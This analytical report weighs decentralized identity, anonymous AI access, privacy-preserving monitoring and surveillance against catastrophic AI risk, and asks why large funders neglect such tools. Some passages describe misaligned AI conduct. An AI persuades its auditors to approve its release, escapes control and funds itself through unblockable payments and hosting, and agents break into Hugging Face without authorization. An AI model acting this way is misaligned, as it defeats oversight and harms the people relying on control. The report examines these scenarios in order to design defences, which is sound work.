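OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded World, which runs the largest system of this kind. Adler and Hitzig also worked at OpenAI, though their paper endorses no particular system. World issues a "Proof of Human" to people after a device called the Orb photographs their irises. More than 18 million people have one, according to The Block's *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026). That is about 0.2 per cent of the world's population, and World had claimed nearly 18 million seven months earlier, in March. Anyone in more than 150 countries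 can now download the app, but they still have to visit an Orb to get the proof, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

In October 2026 World began selling its tools to banks. It cited a 2024 fraud in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent $25.6 million to criminals after a video call where everyone else was a deepfake, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents*. Proof that the callers were human would not have been enough, because the criminals were human too. World's new check for Zoom calls is stricter and compares the picture from the Orb with a fresh selfie and the live video that the other participants see, according to Clubic's *World, de Sam Altman, veut protéger les réunions Zoom*. A criminal using a deepfake of the finance chief should fail this check,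 if the company requires it. World did not name any bank that uses the product.

Regulators have been a bigger obstacle than the technology. Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea have banned World or taken action against it, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*. Kenya's data protection authority ordered the company behind World to delete the biometric data it had collected there. The authority found that the company had skipped a required study of the privacy risks, and that people had not given their data voluntarily because they were paid in cryptocurrency, according to Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another*.

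The European Union is building on government documents instead. A 2024 law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. A May 2025 regulation, cited in *Clear Human Web* (2026), requires services that want to use the wallet to register. In one of the wallet's main formats, the issuer's signature is the same every time a credential is shown, so it works like a serial number. A wallet can avoid this by loading a batch of credentials and using each one once. Two shops then can't match their records of a customer, but a shop and the issuer working together still can.

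Apple and Google phones can also store digital driving licences. In July 2025 Google released free software that uses zero-knowledge proofs to confirm a person's age from such documents. This is good for privacy, but it doesn't limit anyone to one account, because people can prove their age as often as they like.

### What would 100,000 false people cost?

An attacker who can't forge credentials may be able to rent them. Adler and colleagues warned of "authentication farms", in which people verify an account and then hand it over to an AI. If people rented out their credentials for $20 each, 100,000 false accounts on a social network would cost an attacker $2 million. The $20 price is a guess, but some people would probably accept it. One of World's critics, the head of a security company, described a typical recruit as a 19-year-old in Nairobi who signs up for $40 in tokens.

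If renting a credential cost $20, a spammer who earns 50 cents per account would lose money, but a swindler who earns $50 would still profit. The rent would also make the crudest campaigns unaffordable. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to the US telecommunications regulator about its internet rules. If each comment had needed its own credential, the campaign would have cost about $360 million and used about as many credentials as World has issued in total.

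Bans raise the price further. If the social network bans a tenth of the false accounts every week, the attacker has to rent 10,000 new credentials a week to replace them, which costs $200,000 a week, or about $10 million a year. But one rented credential can open an account on each of ten sites, which lowers the price to $2 per account, and people with credentials from several issuers can rent out all of them.

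A government with an intelligence budget in the billions could easily afford these sums. It could also avoid paying by ordering citizens to hand over their credentials or its own issuer to create fake ones. The risk of exposure might deter it more than the price, since 100,000 recruits are much harder to keep secret than 100,000 bots. A misaligned AI that had stolen money could also rent credentials, and might care less about exposure if it expected to win soon afterwards.

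Some of the most dangerous deceptions also need very few accounts. Adler and colleagues worried that AI agents might use false personas to infiltrate the volunteer projects behind important software. The XZ Utils attacker apparently needed only a few fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, and renting three credentials would have cost $60. A project that knew its contributors' real names and employers would have been safer, but a personhood credential hides that information.

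### Persuasion by an AI that doesn't pretend to be human

In arguing for d/acc, Buterin treats persuasion as one of the main ways an AI could take over. Personhood credentials help if the AI persuades people by posing as thousands of humans, but not if people choose to talk to it, as hundreds of millions already do with chatbots every week.

Such conversations can change minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. The researchers worked mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text, and rated it again. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to AI raised agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters,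 including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers increased it by 7 pence.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted its success better than the number of accurate ones. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An AI posing as a human may have to write this way to avoid suspicion. An openly labelled chatbot can answer at once with 300 words, so it may well be more persuasive than a disguised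 one, and credentials can't prevent that persuasion.

The participants were not told whether they were talking to an AI, so the study doesn't show how well a labelled AI would do. The best evidence on labels comes from *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), a Stanford experiment with single written messages. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 points on average, and labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people found the same arguments less persuasive when the label credited an AI. Labels may therefore weaken some AI persuasion, but the evidence doesn't justify relying on them to stop it.

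The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters less if people talk to the same assistant every day, or if the AI needs to persuade someone only once. For example, a misaligned AI might persuade the staff who audit it to approve its release, even though they would know they were talking to an AI.

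### Identifiers for AI agents

An identifier for an AI agent would instead show who is responsible for the agent. It might record the person or company the agent works for, the model it runs on, what it may do and when its permission expires. A customer could authorize an agent to pay bills of up to £500 until Friday, and the bank would check the customer's digital signature before moving any money. World offers a simpler version called AgentKit, which lets people pass their proofs on to an agent.

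Counting agents is harder than counting people. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that proof of personhood doesn't carry over to AI, because anyone can easily copy an agent, and that no current standard can guarantee that two agents are separate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests tying every agent to a human who has only one root credential. If one person's fifty agents praised one another to build a reputation, other agents could then see that all fifty belonged to the same person and count their praise only once.

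Websites, banks and payment companies could enforce such a scheme by turning away agents without an identifier. Cloud companies could cut off an agent whose identifier had been revoked. Courts could hold the owner liable only if the identifier led to a named person or company, which a personhood credential alone does not do. Adler and colleagues expect that once most legitimate agents carry identifiers, agents without one will look suspicious, even if the scheme is voluntary.

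All of this works only when an agent asks for permission. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not request a service, and an intruder that exploits a software flaw bypasses the identity check. An unauthorized agent might have no identifier, or use one it stole from the person whose computer it runs on. Identifiers would mostly help investigators trace agents that started with permission and then exceeded it. Tracing is useful after a fraud or a minor accident, but it would come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

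### What people could lose

Adler and colleagues write that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and that a system based on passports would exclude them. They propose offering several kinds of credential and keeping their use optional, which might even give people without documents access to services they can't use now. But optional credentials can become a requirement in practice, because if most accounts on a site have a badge, readers may dismiss anyone without one as a bot.

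Buterin's deeper objection, made in a June 2025 essay, is that giving everyone exactly one identity is risky even if zero-knowledge proofs hide it. Many people now keep separate accounts for work, friends and politics, and a strict limit would force them to do everything on a site under one pseudonym. It would also make coercion easier, because a government or employer that forced someone to reveal their secret number could work out all their pseudonyms. In the example above, anyone who learns the 7 can calculate the 8 and the 4.

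Allowing three accounts per person would restore some of the separation, but revealing the person's secret would still expose all three. Buterin prefers a world with many kinds of identity, where a person could reveal one without revealing the others. This protection would disappear if nearly every site accepted the same issuer.

He also suggested that the cost of identities should ideally rise with the square of their number. If one cost $1, three would cost $9 and 100,000 would cost $10 billion, so ordinary people could afford a few but nobody could afford a very large number. Renting undermines this, because 100,000 people could each get a first identity for $1 and rent it out.

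These systems also have to trust somebody. The computer scientist John Douceur showed in 2002 that without a central authority, a network generally can't prevent one participant from posing as many. *Identity Amortization* (2026) starts from this result. One partial alternative is a "pseudonym party", where everyone collects a credential in person at the same moment, so that nobody can collect two. But somebody still has to vouch for each party. Having several issuers limits the power of each, but if a site accepts ten and any one is corrupt, that issuer could create as many fake people as it liked. Audits could catch some of this fraud, and sites could then stop accepting the issuer, but its honest users would no longer be able to use their credentials there.

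### How direct is the link to catastrophe?

Any protection that decentralized identity offers against dangerous AI is indirect. Crowds of fake accounts could help a small group seize power by making its support look larger, or could discourage people from preparing for a pandemic. Credentials would make both harder, but the fake accounts would be only one part of either plan, and the groups most capable of a coup are also the most likely to control an issuer of credentials.

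Credentials that prove a specific qualification might help more against biological attacks. A company that sells synthetic DNA needs to know that a customer works at a legitimate laboratory, and a digital credential could confirm that. A careful phone call could too, so the main benefit would be speed and privacy. A misaligned AI might need accounts with banks and cloud companies to gather resources. These companies can already ask for identity documents, and an AI that can pay or deceive one real person can get past a check of either documents or digital credentials.

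Decentralized identity is therefore a weak candidate for improving AI safety, although it may be worth having for the fraud it prevents. An AI safety funder has little reason to pay for another wallet when governments are already paying for them and World raised $52.5 million from a token sale in July 2026. A small research grant could still be worthwhile, because the value of the approach depends on the price of renting someone else's credential. A team could measure that price by trying to rent a thousand credentials with the issuers' permission.

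## Could privacy tools and decentralization make AI risk worse?

Some of these tools probably could make AI risk worse. Anonymous access to powerful AI models makes it harder for a company to notice a customer who keeps trying to misuse them, and payment or hosting systems that nobody can switch off could help an AI that has escaped its owners' control. But privacy also makes it harder for a government or an AI company to dominate everyone else.

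### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument that safety might require mass surveillance comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagined a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks we were lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

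His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The argument for surveillance has four steps:

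1. Some future technology will let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction.
2. Among billions of people, a few would use it even if they were certain to be caught or killed.
3. Bans, secrecy, deterrence and protective technology can't be relied on to stop all of them.
4. Governments would therefore have to watch everyone closely enough to intercept an attack while someone is preparing it.

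The second step makes partial measures weak. Suppose 10,000 people are willing to use such a weapon, and it would take between 1 and 10,000 of them to devastate civilization, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing people prevents disaster only if devastation takes more than 5,000 attackers, which has a probability of about 7.5 per cent. (Bostrom suggests 5 or 10 per cent.) Police who stopped 99 per cent of the attackers would leave 100, and would prevent disaster only half the time. Surveillance would have to be nearly complete, so a privacy tool that only a few people used could defeat it if the attackers were among them.

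Bostrom illustrated such surveillance with a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. It uploads video and sound, AI looks for suspicious activity, and officers review whatever the AI flags. He estimated that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. Encryption would not defeat it, because the cameras could see what people type. Privacy tools are more of an obstacle to milder and more likely kinds of surveillance, such as monitoring messages, payments and questions to AI models.

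Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and did not conclude that governments should build this system. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". But he warned that governments might need the system in place before they could see the danger, because a blogger could spread a lethal discovery within days.

### How strong is the case for surveillance?

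In his January 2025 essay, Buterin cited the freedom tag as an example of trusting central authorities too much. He noted that Covid may have come from government-funded research into making viruses more dangerous. Bostrom partly agrees, writing that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that political progress might end for good if the wrong group captured a world government.

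A permanent tyranny is a catastrophe, so it belongs in the same calculation. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a black-ball technology, and surveillance would prevent disaster in half of those cases, reducing the risk by 10 percentage points. If the surveillance system has a 15 per cent chance of leading to permanent tyranny, it does more harm than good, but with a 5 per cent chance it would be worth having. Nobody knows the real numbers, and people may disagree about surveillance only because they trust governments to different degrees.

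The third step is also open to doubt. Buterin prefers to make people harder to hurt, and Bostrom also recommends developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones. If air filters and vaccines could contain any plague, nobody would need to watch every amateur biologist. But Bostrom argues that with some weapons, the attacker may keep the advantage however far technology advances. For example, there may never be an affordable defence against a nuclear explosion.

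Narrower monitoring could also reduce some of the danger. Bostrom suggests background checks in certain laboratories, and having a few closely watched companies make synthetic DNA instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. These measures affect thousands of people instead of billions, and private access to a chatbot doesn't interfere with them.

Surveillance of citizens does little to restrain armies, which Buterin considers the most likely cause of an AI disaster. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance is as likely to worsen conflicts between states as to calm them.

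### Anonymous access to AI models

An AI company can refuse a dangerous request without knowing who sent it. But accounts let the company link requests from different days and ban a customer who keeps trying. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the attackers had already broken into a few of their targets.

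On 1 October 2026 the Ethereum Foundation launched zkAPI, which lets people pay for AI models without revealing who they are, according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation launches zkAPI to let users pay for AI models* (2026). A user deposits cryptocurrency on Ethereum, and her computer produces a zero-knowledge proof that she owns one of the deposits, without showing which. A server checks the proof and gives her a temporary key with a spending limit. She uses this key to send questions to the AI company. The company can read the questions, but the payment doesn't reveal who she is or which earlier questions were hers.

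The system has to stop people from spending the same money twice. *ZK API Usage Credits*, published by Crapis and Buterin in February, describes a design that exposes cheaters the way Schnorr's method exposes anyone who reuses a random number. Each payment uses a numbered ticket. The user's secret k and the ticket number determine a second hidden number a, and the request has a public fingerprint x. The user has to send y = k + a·x.

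Suppose y = k + a·x, with arithmetic modulo 11, k = 7 and a = 4. A request with x = 3 gives y = 8, which doesn't reveal k. If she uses the same ticket for a request with x = 5, she has to send y = 5. Anyone can then calculate a = (5 − 8)/(5 − 3) = 4 and k = 8 − 4·3 = 7, and take her deposit. In the version the Foundation launched, a double payment reveals only that someone tried to pay twice.

This stops cheating over payment, but not misuse of the model. Crapis and Buterin therefore proposed a second deposit, which the company can destroy if a user breaks its rules, for instance by asking for help with a weapon. The company can't keep the money, so it doesn't profit from false accusations, and a public record shows every deposit it destroys. Losing $100 might deter a prankster, but a terrorist group would treat it as a small expense. The penalty also works only if a single request is clearly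 dangerous, because the company can't see an alarming pattern across requests that each look harmless.

In the online discussion of the design, one participant gave the example that the company could no longer connect a user's question about a local restaurant to the same user's question about how to overthrow the Iranian government. Keeping those questions unconnected could save the life of a dissident in Tehran.

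On 16 October Buterin described a "paranoid mode" wrapper for his own AI agent. CoinGape's *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin Builds Privacy-Focused AI Agent* (2026) reports that it combines zkAPI with three other protections. Each conversation takes a separate route through Tor, a network that hides users' internet addresses. Random dummy traffic makes it harder to tell when he is sending a real query. A model on his own computer rewrites his prompts, because their details or writing style could identify him. Faridi (2026), in *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Unveils "Paranoid Mode" Privacy Stack For AI Agents*, adds that the wrapper is compatible with OpenAI's interface, so it should work with a lot of existing software.

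The protection is incomplete. Buterin warned that it weakens if an AI company works with the operator of a Tor entry point and manipulates the timing of messages. In the discussion of the payment design, a former Hugging Face engineer pointed out that companies might group anonymous requests by their length and response time. Another comment on *ZK API Usage Credits* noted that the deposit is public and that cryptocurrency exchange records may link it to a name. These gaps make the system less useful to attackers, but they also increase the danger to dissidents who trust it.

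Buterin also tested the approach by asking for diet and exercise advice based on his health and travel data. According to COINTURK's *Vitalik Buterin, yapay zeka deneyinde gizlilik odaklı yöntemi açıkladı*, he found that the less his local model revealed, the less the stronger remote model could help. This trade-off may hurt honest users more than attackers, because good medical advice depends on personal details and a question about a weapon can be asked without them.

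zkAPI had been running for about two weeks when Buterin described his wrapper, so there is hardly any record to judge it by. That it will help attackers is an inference from what AI companies can no longer see. How much it helps them also depends on the alternatives. Buterin already runs an open model on his own graphics card, according to iProUP's *Buterin no confía en la nube y creó su propio escudo* (2026), and no company can monitor that. Anonymous access to closed models mainly gives attackers whatever open models can't yet do, which is a lead of roughly six months. AI companies could reduce the danger by reserving the strongest hacking and biology abilities for customers whose identity they have checked.

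### Training runs that nobody can inspect

Privacy technology could also undermine a limit on AI training by helping a customer hide a training run from the cloud company that owns the chips, though some methods are too slow to be practical. If fully homomorphic encryption makes a calculation take 1,000 times as long, a $100 million training run would cost about $100 billion. Secure enclaves are more realistic because they add only a few per cent to the computing time.

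The cloud company would still know how many chips the customer rented and for how long. That is enough to enforce a limit on the size of a training run, but not a ban on certain training data, such as the genomes of dangerous viruses. Enclaves can also prove which program ran, so a government could allow secrecy only for customers who provide that proof.

Developers can also spread training over many owners' machines, which leaves inspectors no single site to visit. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect openly trained a 10-billion-parameter model on computers across three continents, though the model was far smaller than the leading ones. Hidden training on a dangerous scale is still conjecture. No treaty yet limits training runs, so nobody can have used privacy technology to evade one.

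Efficiency may be a bigger problem for such limits than secrecy. California's SB-1047 bill would have covered new models that cost over $100 million to train. Buterin pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had since trained an excellent model for $6 million, and that costs were shifting from training models to running them. A rule based on training costs would miss both developments even if inspectors could see everything.

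### Payments and hosting with no off switch

Criminals have already exploited a payment system that nobody could switch off. Tornado Cash is a program on Ethereum that mixes users' money to hide where it came from. In 2022 the US government sanctioned it and said North Korean hackers had laundered more than $455 million through it. The program kept running despite the sanctions, which the US lifted in 2025.

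The idea that an AI acting without authorization would use such systems to survive is still conjecture. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did act without authorization, but they were running in OpenAI's tests, so the company could shut them down. An AI that had copied itself elsewhere would need computers and a way to pay for them. If it needed eight data-centre chips at $2.50 an hour each, running one copy would cost about $175,000 a year.

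A bank could freeze an escaped AI's account, but nobody could freeze its private balance on a blockchain. The Block lists payments between AI agents among the intended uses of zkAPI. Buterin lets his own agents spend up to $100 a day without his approval, according to iProUP, but an escaped AI would have no owner to set a limit.

Hosting is probably a greater obstacle for the AI than payment. Every chip is in a building that somebody can disconnect, and large models run best on chips with fast connections between them, which are easier to find in a data centre than in scattered homes. A hosting network designed so that no owner can stop a customer's program would remove much of this protection. Hosts could instead ask agents for credentials. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a research proposal, would let an agent prove that it has a human's authorization without revealing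 who that human is. Malwa notes that it might make everyone dependent on a few credential issuers.

### Whom does privacy protect?

Privacy protects some of the people who might prevent a catastrophe. An employee who asks her company's own chatbot how to report its safety failures may be telling the company what she plans to do. Researchers need protection too. OONI, which measures internet censorship with the help of volunteers, has developed credentials that help it guard against forged reports while keeping the volunteers anonymous. Without anonymity, fewer people in repressive countries would dare to take part.

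Privacy also limits the power of whoever controls the strongest AI. If most people discuss their work, health and politics with a few companies' chatbots, those companies could list everyone who asked about a protest, and so could a government that can give them orders. Ethereum Foundation (2025) similarly argues that privacy protects democratic processes by letting people think and communicate without coercion. In April, Buterin said he feared that people would undo recent progress on privacy by handing their whole lives to AI in the cloud. Dobler reports that Buterin warned that AI safety could otherwise lead to domination by a few.

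Hiding personal data may do less against ordinary persuasion than against blackmail. In the British experiments, AI seemed to persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information, which it can do without knowing anyone's secrets. But an AI or a dictator who knows about an official's affair or debts can blackmail that official, and privacy tools can keep such facts hidden.

### Can monitoring respect privacy?

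Companies can catch some misuse without identifying anyone. zkAPI hides the customer's identity but not the content of the request, so software can still check each request and refuse the dangerous ones. If the content also has to stay private, the software can run inside a secure enclave that reveals only whether the request passed.

Repeated misuse is harder to catch, but there are ways to keep a record of misconduct that only the user's own device can read. EthSystems' *zk-promises (stateful anonymous credentials)* describes one of them. A simplified version would work like this:

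1. A user gets a credential with a hidden count of strikes, which starts at zero.
2. With each request, her device gives the AI company a one-time ticket.
3. If the request breaks the rules, the company posts the ticket on a public noticeboard.
4. Before her next request, her device looks for her tickets on the board and updates the count. It then proves in zero knowledge that it has done so and that she has fewer than three strikes.

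The company learns only whether she passes. It can block a persistent offender without knowing who she is or which other requests were hers. A points system could also cover requests that are harmless on their own. Each question about growing viruses might add two points towards a limit of 100, though a virologist would then need another credential showing that she works in a laboratory.

Errors would be a serious problem. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000, a user who sent 3,000 a year would have a 58 per cent chance of getting three strikes and losing access within the year. She could appeal, but she would have to show somebody the request. A real offender could get around a ban by renting another person's credential.

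False alarms would do more harm if the company reported them to the police. Suppose 500 million people use AI and 100 of them are planning mass murder. If the software catches 99 of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag about 500,000 innocent people, or about 5,000 for every plotter. Bostrom thought that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support jailing 100 innocent people for each real plotter. The ratio here is about 50 times higher, so these alarms could justify at most a closer look.

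Somebody also has to decide what the software looks for. In 2021 Apple planned to have iPhones compare photos bound for its online storage with a list of known child-abuse images, and to alert the company after about 30 matches. To stop a government from adding other pictures, Apple would use only entries supplied by child-safety organizations in at least two countries. Security researchers objected that governments could still force Apple to search for political material, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022. Monitoring AI use would be harder to limit, because deciding what counts as help with a weapon takes judgement. Publishing the exact rules would show attackers what to avoid, but if the rules were secret, they could be written to cover trade unionists without the public knowing.

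One protection against a corrupt monitor is to require several keyholders to cooperate to identify a user. Suppose any three of five can do it together, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least three are corrupt is then about 0.1 per cent. But if all five obey the same government, and it has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, having several keyholders adds no protection. It also doesn't protect dissidents if the law requires keyholders to identify them, even if every keyholder is honest.

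Public records can expose some abuses. Under Crapis and Buterin's design, anyone could see how many deposits a company had destroyed, but they couldn't easily tell whether the users deserved it, because the company doesn't have to publish its evidence. The strike system protects users better from persecution, since the company can't single out a known user. But EthSystems warns that this protection weakens if the company controls the only noticeboard.

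This kind of monitoring can therefore resolve much of the conflict over models on a company's servers, if the rules are clear and the people who set them are honest. It doesn't address open models on private computers.

### Which tools help, and which are dangerous?

The ratings below are judgements about the expected effect on catastrophic AI risk. They assume that people use each tool widely.

| Tool | Expected effect | Main reason |
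|---|---|---|
| Repairs to open-source software | Good | Leave fewer flaws for attackers and misaligned AI |
| Enclaves and proofs for audits | Good | Let outsiders check models without obtaining the weights |
| Privacy tools for shared health data | Good, but indirect | May persuade more people to contribute to outbreak warnings |
| Decentralized identity | Slightly good | Makes crowds of fake accounts more expensive |
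| Anonymous access with strike limits | Unclear, but better than without limits | Protects dissidents and still excludes some repeat offenders |
| Anonymous access without limits, ordinary models | Unclear | Protects dissidents and attackers alike |
| Anonymous access, most dangerous abilities | Bad | Removes a check where one misuse could kill many people |
| Secret computing for large training runs | Bad, unless the customer proves what ran | Makes rules on training harder to enforce |
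| Payments that nobody can block | Unclear | Help people under repressive governments, criminals and possibly escaped AI |
| Hosting that nobody can switch off | Bad | Could make an escaped AI impossible to stop |

Most of the unclear ratings depend on which catastrophe seems most likely. Someone who mainly fears an engineered plague will probably consider anonymous access to AI harmful, while someone who fears an AI-backed dictatorship may consider it essential. A funder who takes both dangers seriously could support strike limits and private screening instead of unlimited anonymity.

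## Why have the large funders held back, and are their reasons good?

No large AI safety funder appears to have explained in public why it gives so little to general-purpose privacy tools, digital identity or the upkeep of open-source software. Coefficient Giving has said of its choices in general that it concentrates on the worst risks from AI and has too few staff to examine every promising proposal. These are good reasons to leave digital identity to others, but not to neglect the open-source software that AI companies and power grids depend on.

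Other explanations are guesses with little direct evidence behind them. The funders may expect somebody else to pay, fear giving attackers new tools, or want to avoid cryptocurrency after the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Nearly all the evidence on motives concerns Coefficient and its main donor, Good Ventures, so it may not explain the choices of Jaan Tallinn or the Future of Life Institute.

### What counts as AI safety?

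*Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, is Coefficient's fullest statement of its aims. They wrote that the organization focuses on the highest-stakes risks and named three: extreme misuse, such as bioweapons or authoritarian control; humans losing control of AI agents; and changes so fast that they set off security crises. They did not list everyday harms to privacy.

Coefficient applies the same test to security. Berger and Oehlsen value information security as a way to stop dangerous AI systems from spreading. A job advertisement for a grantmaker in this field, copied on Jobera, lists protecting model weights and algorithmic breakthroughs as part of the work. In its governance call, Coefficient invited proposals on cybersecurity for model weights and on transparency that preserves privacy. It excluded work without major relevance to a global catastrophe, and mentioned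 neither identity credentials nor open-source maintenance. The AI Safety Fund similarly limited its cybersecurity call to AI systems that people use in security work. These funders count cryptography and security as AI safety when they protect an AI system or help people inspect it.

People outside the funding organizations have also disagreed about what counts as AI safety funding. A widely read overview of the field's funding, updated in January 2025, counted research on risks from advanced AI and left out near-term concerns such as jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. A reader replied that research on cryptography, information security and decentralization belonged in the count.

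In the overview's list, which also includes jobs and fairness, "privacy" probably means the harm AI does to people's privacy, for example when a chatbot reveals a customer's medical history. The word may not cover privacy-enhancing technology, a set of methods with some uses that have nothing to do with personal data. In the Gemini pilots, these methods kept an evaluator's test questions secret from Google. The overview is therefore weak evidence that funders have rejected the methods, especially since its author wasn't speaking for a funder.

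Coefficient's own definition doesn't clearly exclude general-purpose privacy tools either. Berger and Oehlsen worry that authoritarian regimes could use AI for surveillance and personalized propaganda, and so make their power permanent. Supporters of d/acc want private communication and private access to AI for the same reason. To reject those tools, Coefficient would need a further argument, for instance that a regime with such powerful surveillance could ban them. That may be right, but Coefficient doesn't seem to have argued it publicly.

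The definition is hardest to defend as a reason for neglecting open-source security. In an appeal to security specialists, Coefficient Giving warned of attackers who might secretly alter models, steal them, or steal computing power for dangerous training. It expects these attackers to include misaligned AIs. Any of these attacks could begin with a flaw in open-source software on an AI company's servers. One project in Foresight Institute's *Security technologies for securing AI systems* tests how well language models can hack, partly because a misaligned model might attack the servers it runs on to escape human control. A repair to Linux or to a sandbox program such as Firecracker would therefore meet Coefficient's definition, though a repair to a photo editor usually would not.

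The boundary may also move. In October 2025 the organization renamed its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI". Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) says that most of the best opportunities are still in preventing catastrophes, but that the programme will probably broaden. Decentralized identity would still fit poorly, because its link to catastrophe is so indirect.

### Is there enough time?

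In September 2026 Coefficient Giving said that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, might arrive within a few years. One of its teams looks for projects that would matter most in that case. But Coefficient gave short timelines as a reason to make grants faster, not to refuse privacy work, and said that most of its work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took longer. The argument that d/acc is too slow comes from the critics Buterin answered in January 2025, and there is no evidence that any funder has decided a grant on that basis.

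How much a funder should discount slow projects depends on how soon transformative AI is likely to arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance it arrives within one year and a 60 per cent chance it arrives within four, and that a defence is worthless unless people have installed it by then. A project that takes a year to reach users keeps 80 per cent of its value and one that takes four years keeps 40 per cent, so the slower project has to be twice as good to compete.

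Paying maintainers is one of the quicker defences. Somebody who already knows the software can start within weeks, and fixes usually reach companies within a few months. Identity systems are much slower, because even after governments issue digital wallets, shops and websites still have to start accepting them.

Audit tools fall in between. OpenMined took more than four years to get from its first AI safety grant to the tests of Gemini, though later audits can reuse the same software. General-purpose tools for encrypted computation may take longer, because each hospital or bank has to adapt its own systems.

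Faster AI progress can also make defensive work easier. In 2025, Coefficient Giving observed that new AI capabilities were helping researchers scale up formal verification and improve security systems.

### Will somebody else pay?

Coefficient looks for work that others neglect, so its staff might assume that blockchain companies will pay for cryptography and that software companies will pay for the libraries they use. This is a plausible guess at their reasoning, but no statement confirming it has turned up.

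Companies have begun to pay for open-source security. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation will manage the money and help maintainers with the flood of AI-generated reports. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered $1 billion in AI credits to cyber defenders in September.

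The credits are nominally worth 80 times as much as the grants, but maintainers can't use them as income. At $150,000 a person, $12.5 million would employ 83 maintainers for a year. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, warned in the Linux Foundation's announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem. He wanted overworked maintainers to get help sorting and processing reports. His warning is a good argument against simply sending money to projects, but a much weaker one against paying people to sort reports.

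Philanthropy could also replace company money. If Coefficient promised $10 million a year for maintenance, the seven companies might give less. Coefficient could reduce this risk by matching what companies contribute, or by funding old software libraries in hospital and power equipment that no large company feels responsible for.

Large funders have better reason to expect others to pay for digital identity, which European governments already finance, and for faster zero-knowledge proofs, which blockchain companies need. That expectation is unconvincing for proofs and enclaves designed for AI audits, because Coefficient itself is the main known funder of that work. For general-purpose privacy tools, the expectation is somewhere in between, now that the Ethereum Foundation is spending less.

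### Too few grantmakers

Coefficient Giving's most plainly stated reason is a shortage of staff. It said in the September post that staff time was the main thing keeping it from increasing its impact, and that it would keep refusing many proposals, even good ones. It also said in a job advertisement that its technical team had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals, and in another appeal that it was acutely short of capacity.

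This shortage favours large grants to organizations that the staff already know. Coefficient expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, or roughly $600,000 a week. The University of Illinois grant for zero-knowledge proofs was $615,000, about one week's share of that total. If the grantmaker needed a month to understand the mathematics and consult outside cryptographers, they could have moved about $2.5 million elsewhere in that time.

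Small projects are affected most. In its governance call, Coefficient said that other funders should ideally support projects costing less than $200,000 a year. A grant for one maintainer at $150,000 a year would fall below that limit. Some time earlier, Todd, who had helped judge applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that Open Philanthropy's size and limited capacity made it relatively easy to miss new organizations that needed less than $250,000.

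Coefficient's switch from its governance call to recruiting founders worsens the shortage. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* acknowledges that recruiting founders takes much more staff time than investigating applications and renewals. A cryptographer with a good idea may therefore have to wait until a grantmaker notices the same gap.

A shortage of specialist knowledge is another constraint, but it is easing. Coefficient Giving has said that most people working on catastrophic AI risk lack the necessary experience in information security. By May 2026 it employed a grantmaker who specialized in the subject, Abbey Chaver (Coefficient Giving, *Day in the Life*, 2026), and it also advertised for an AI information security specialist that year.

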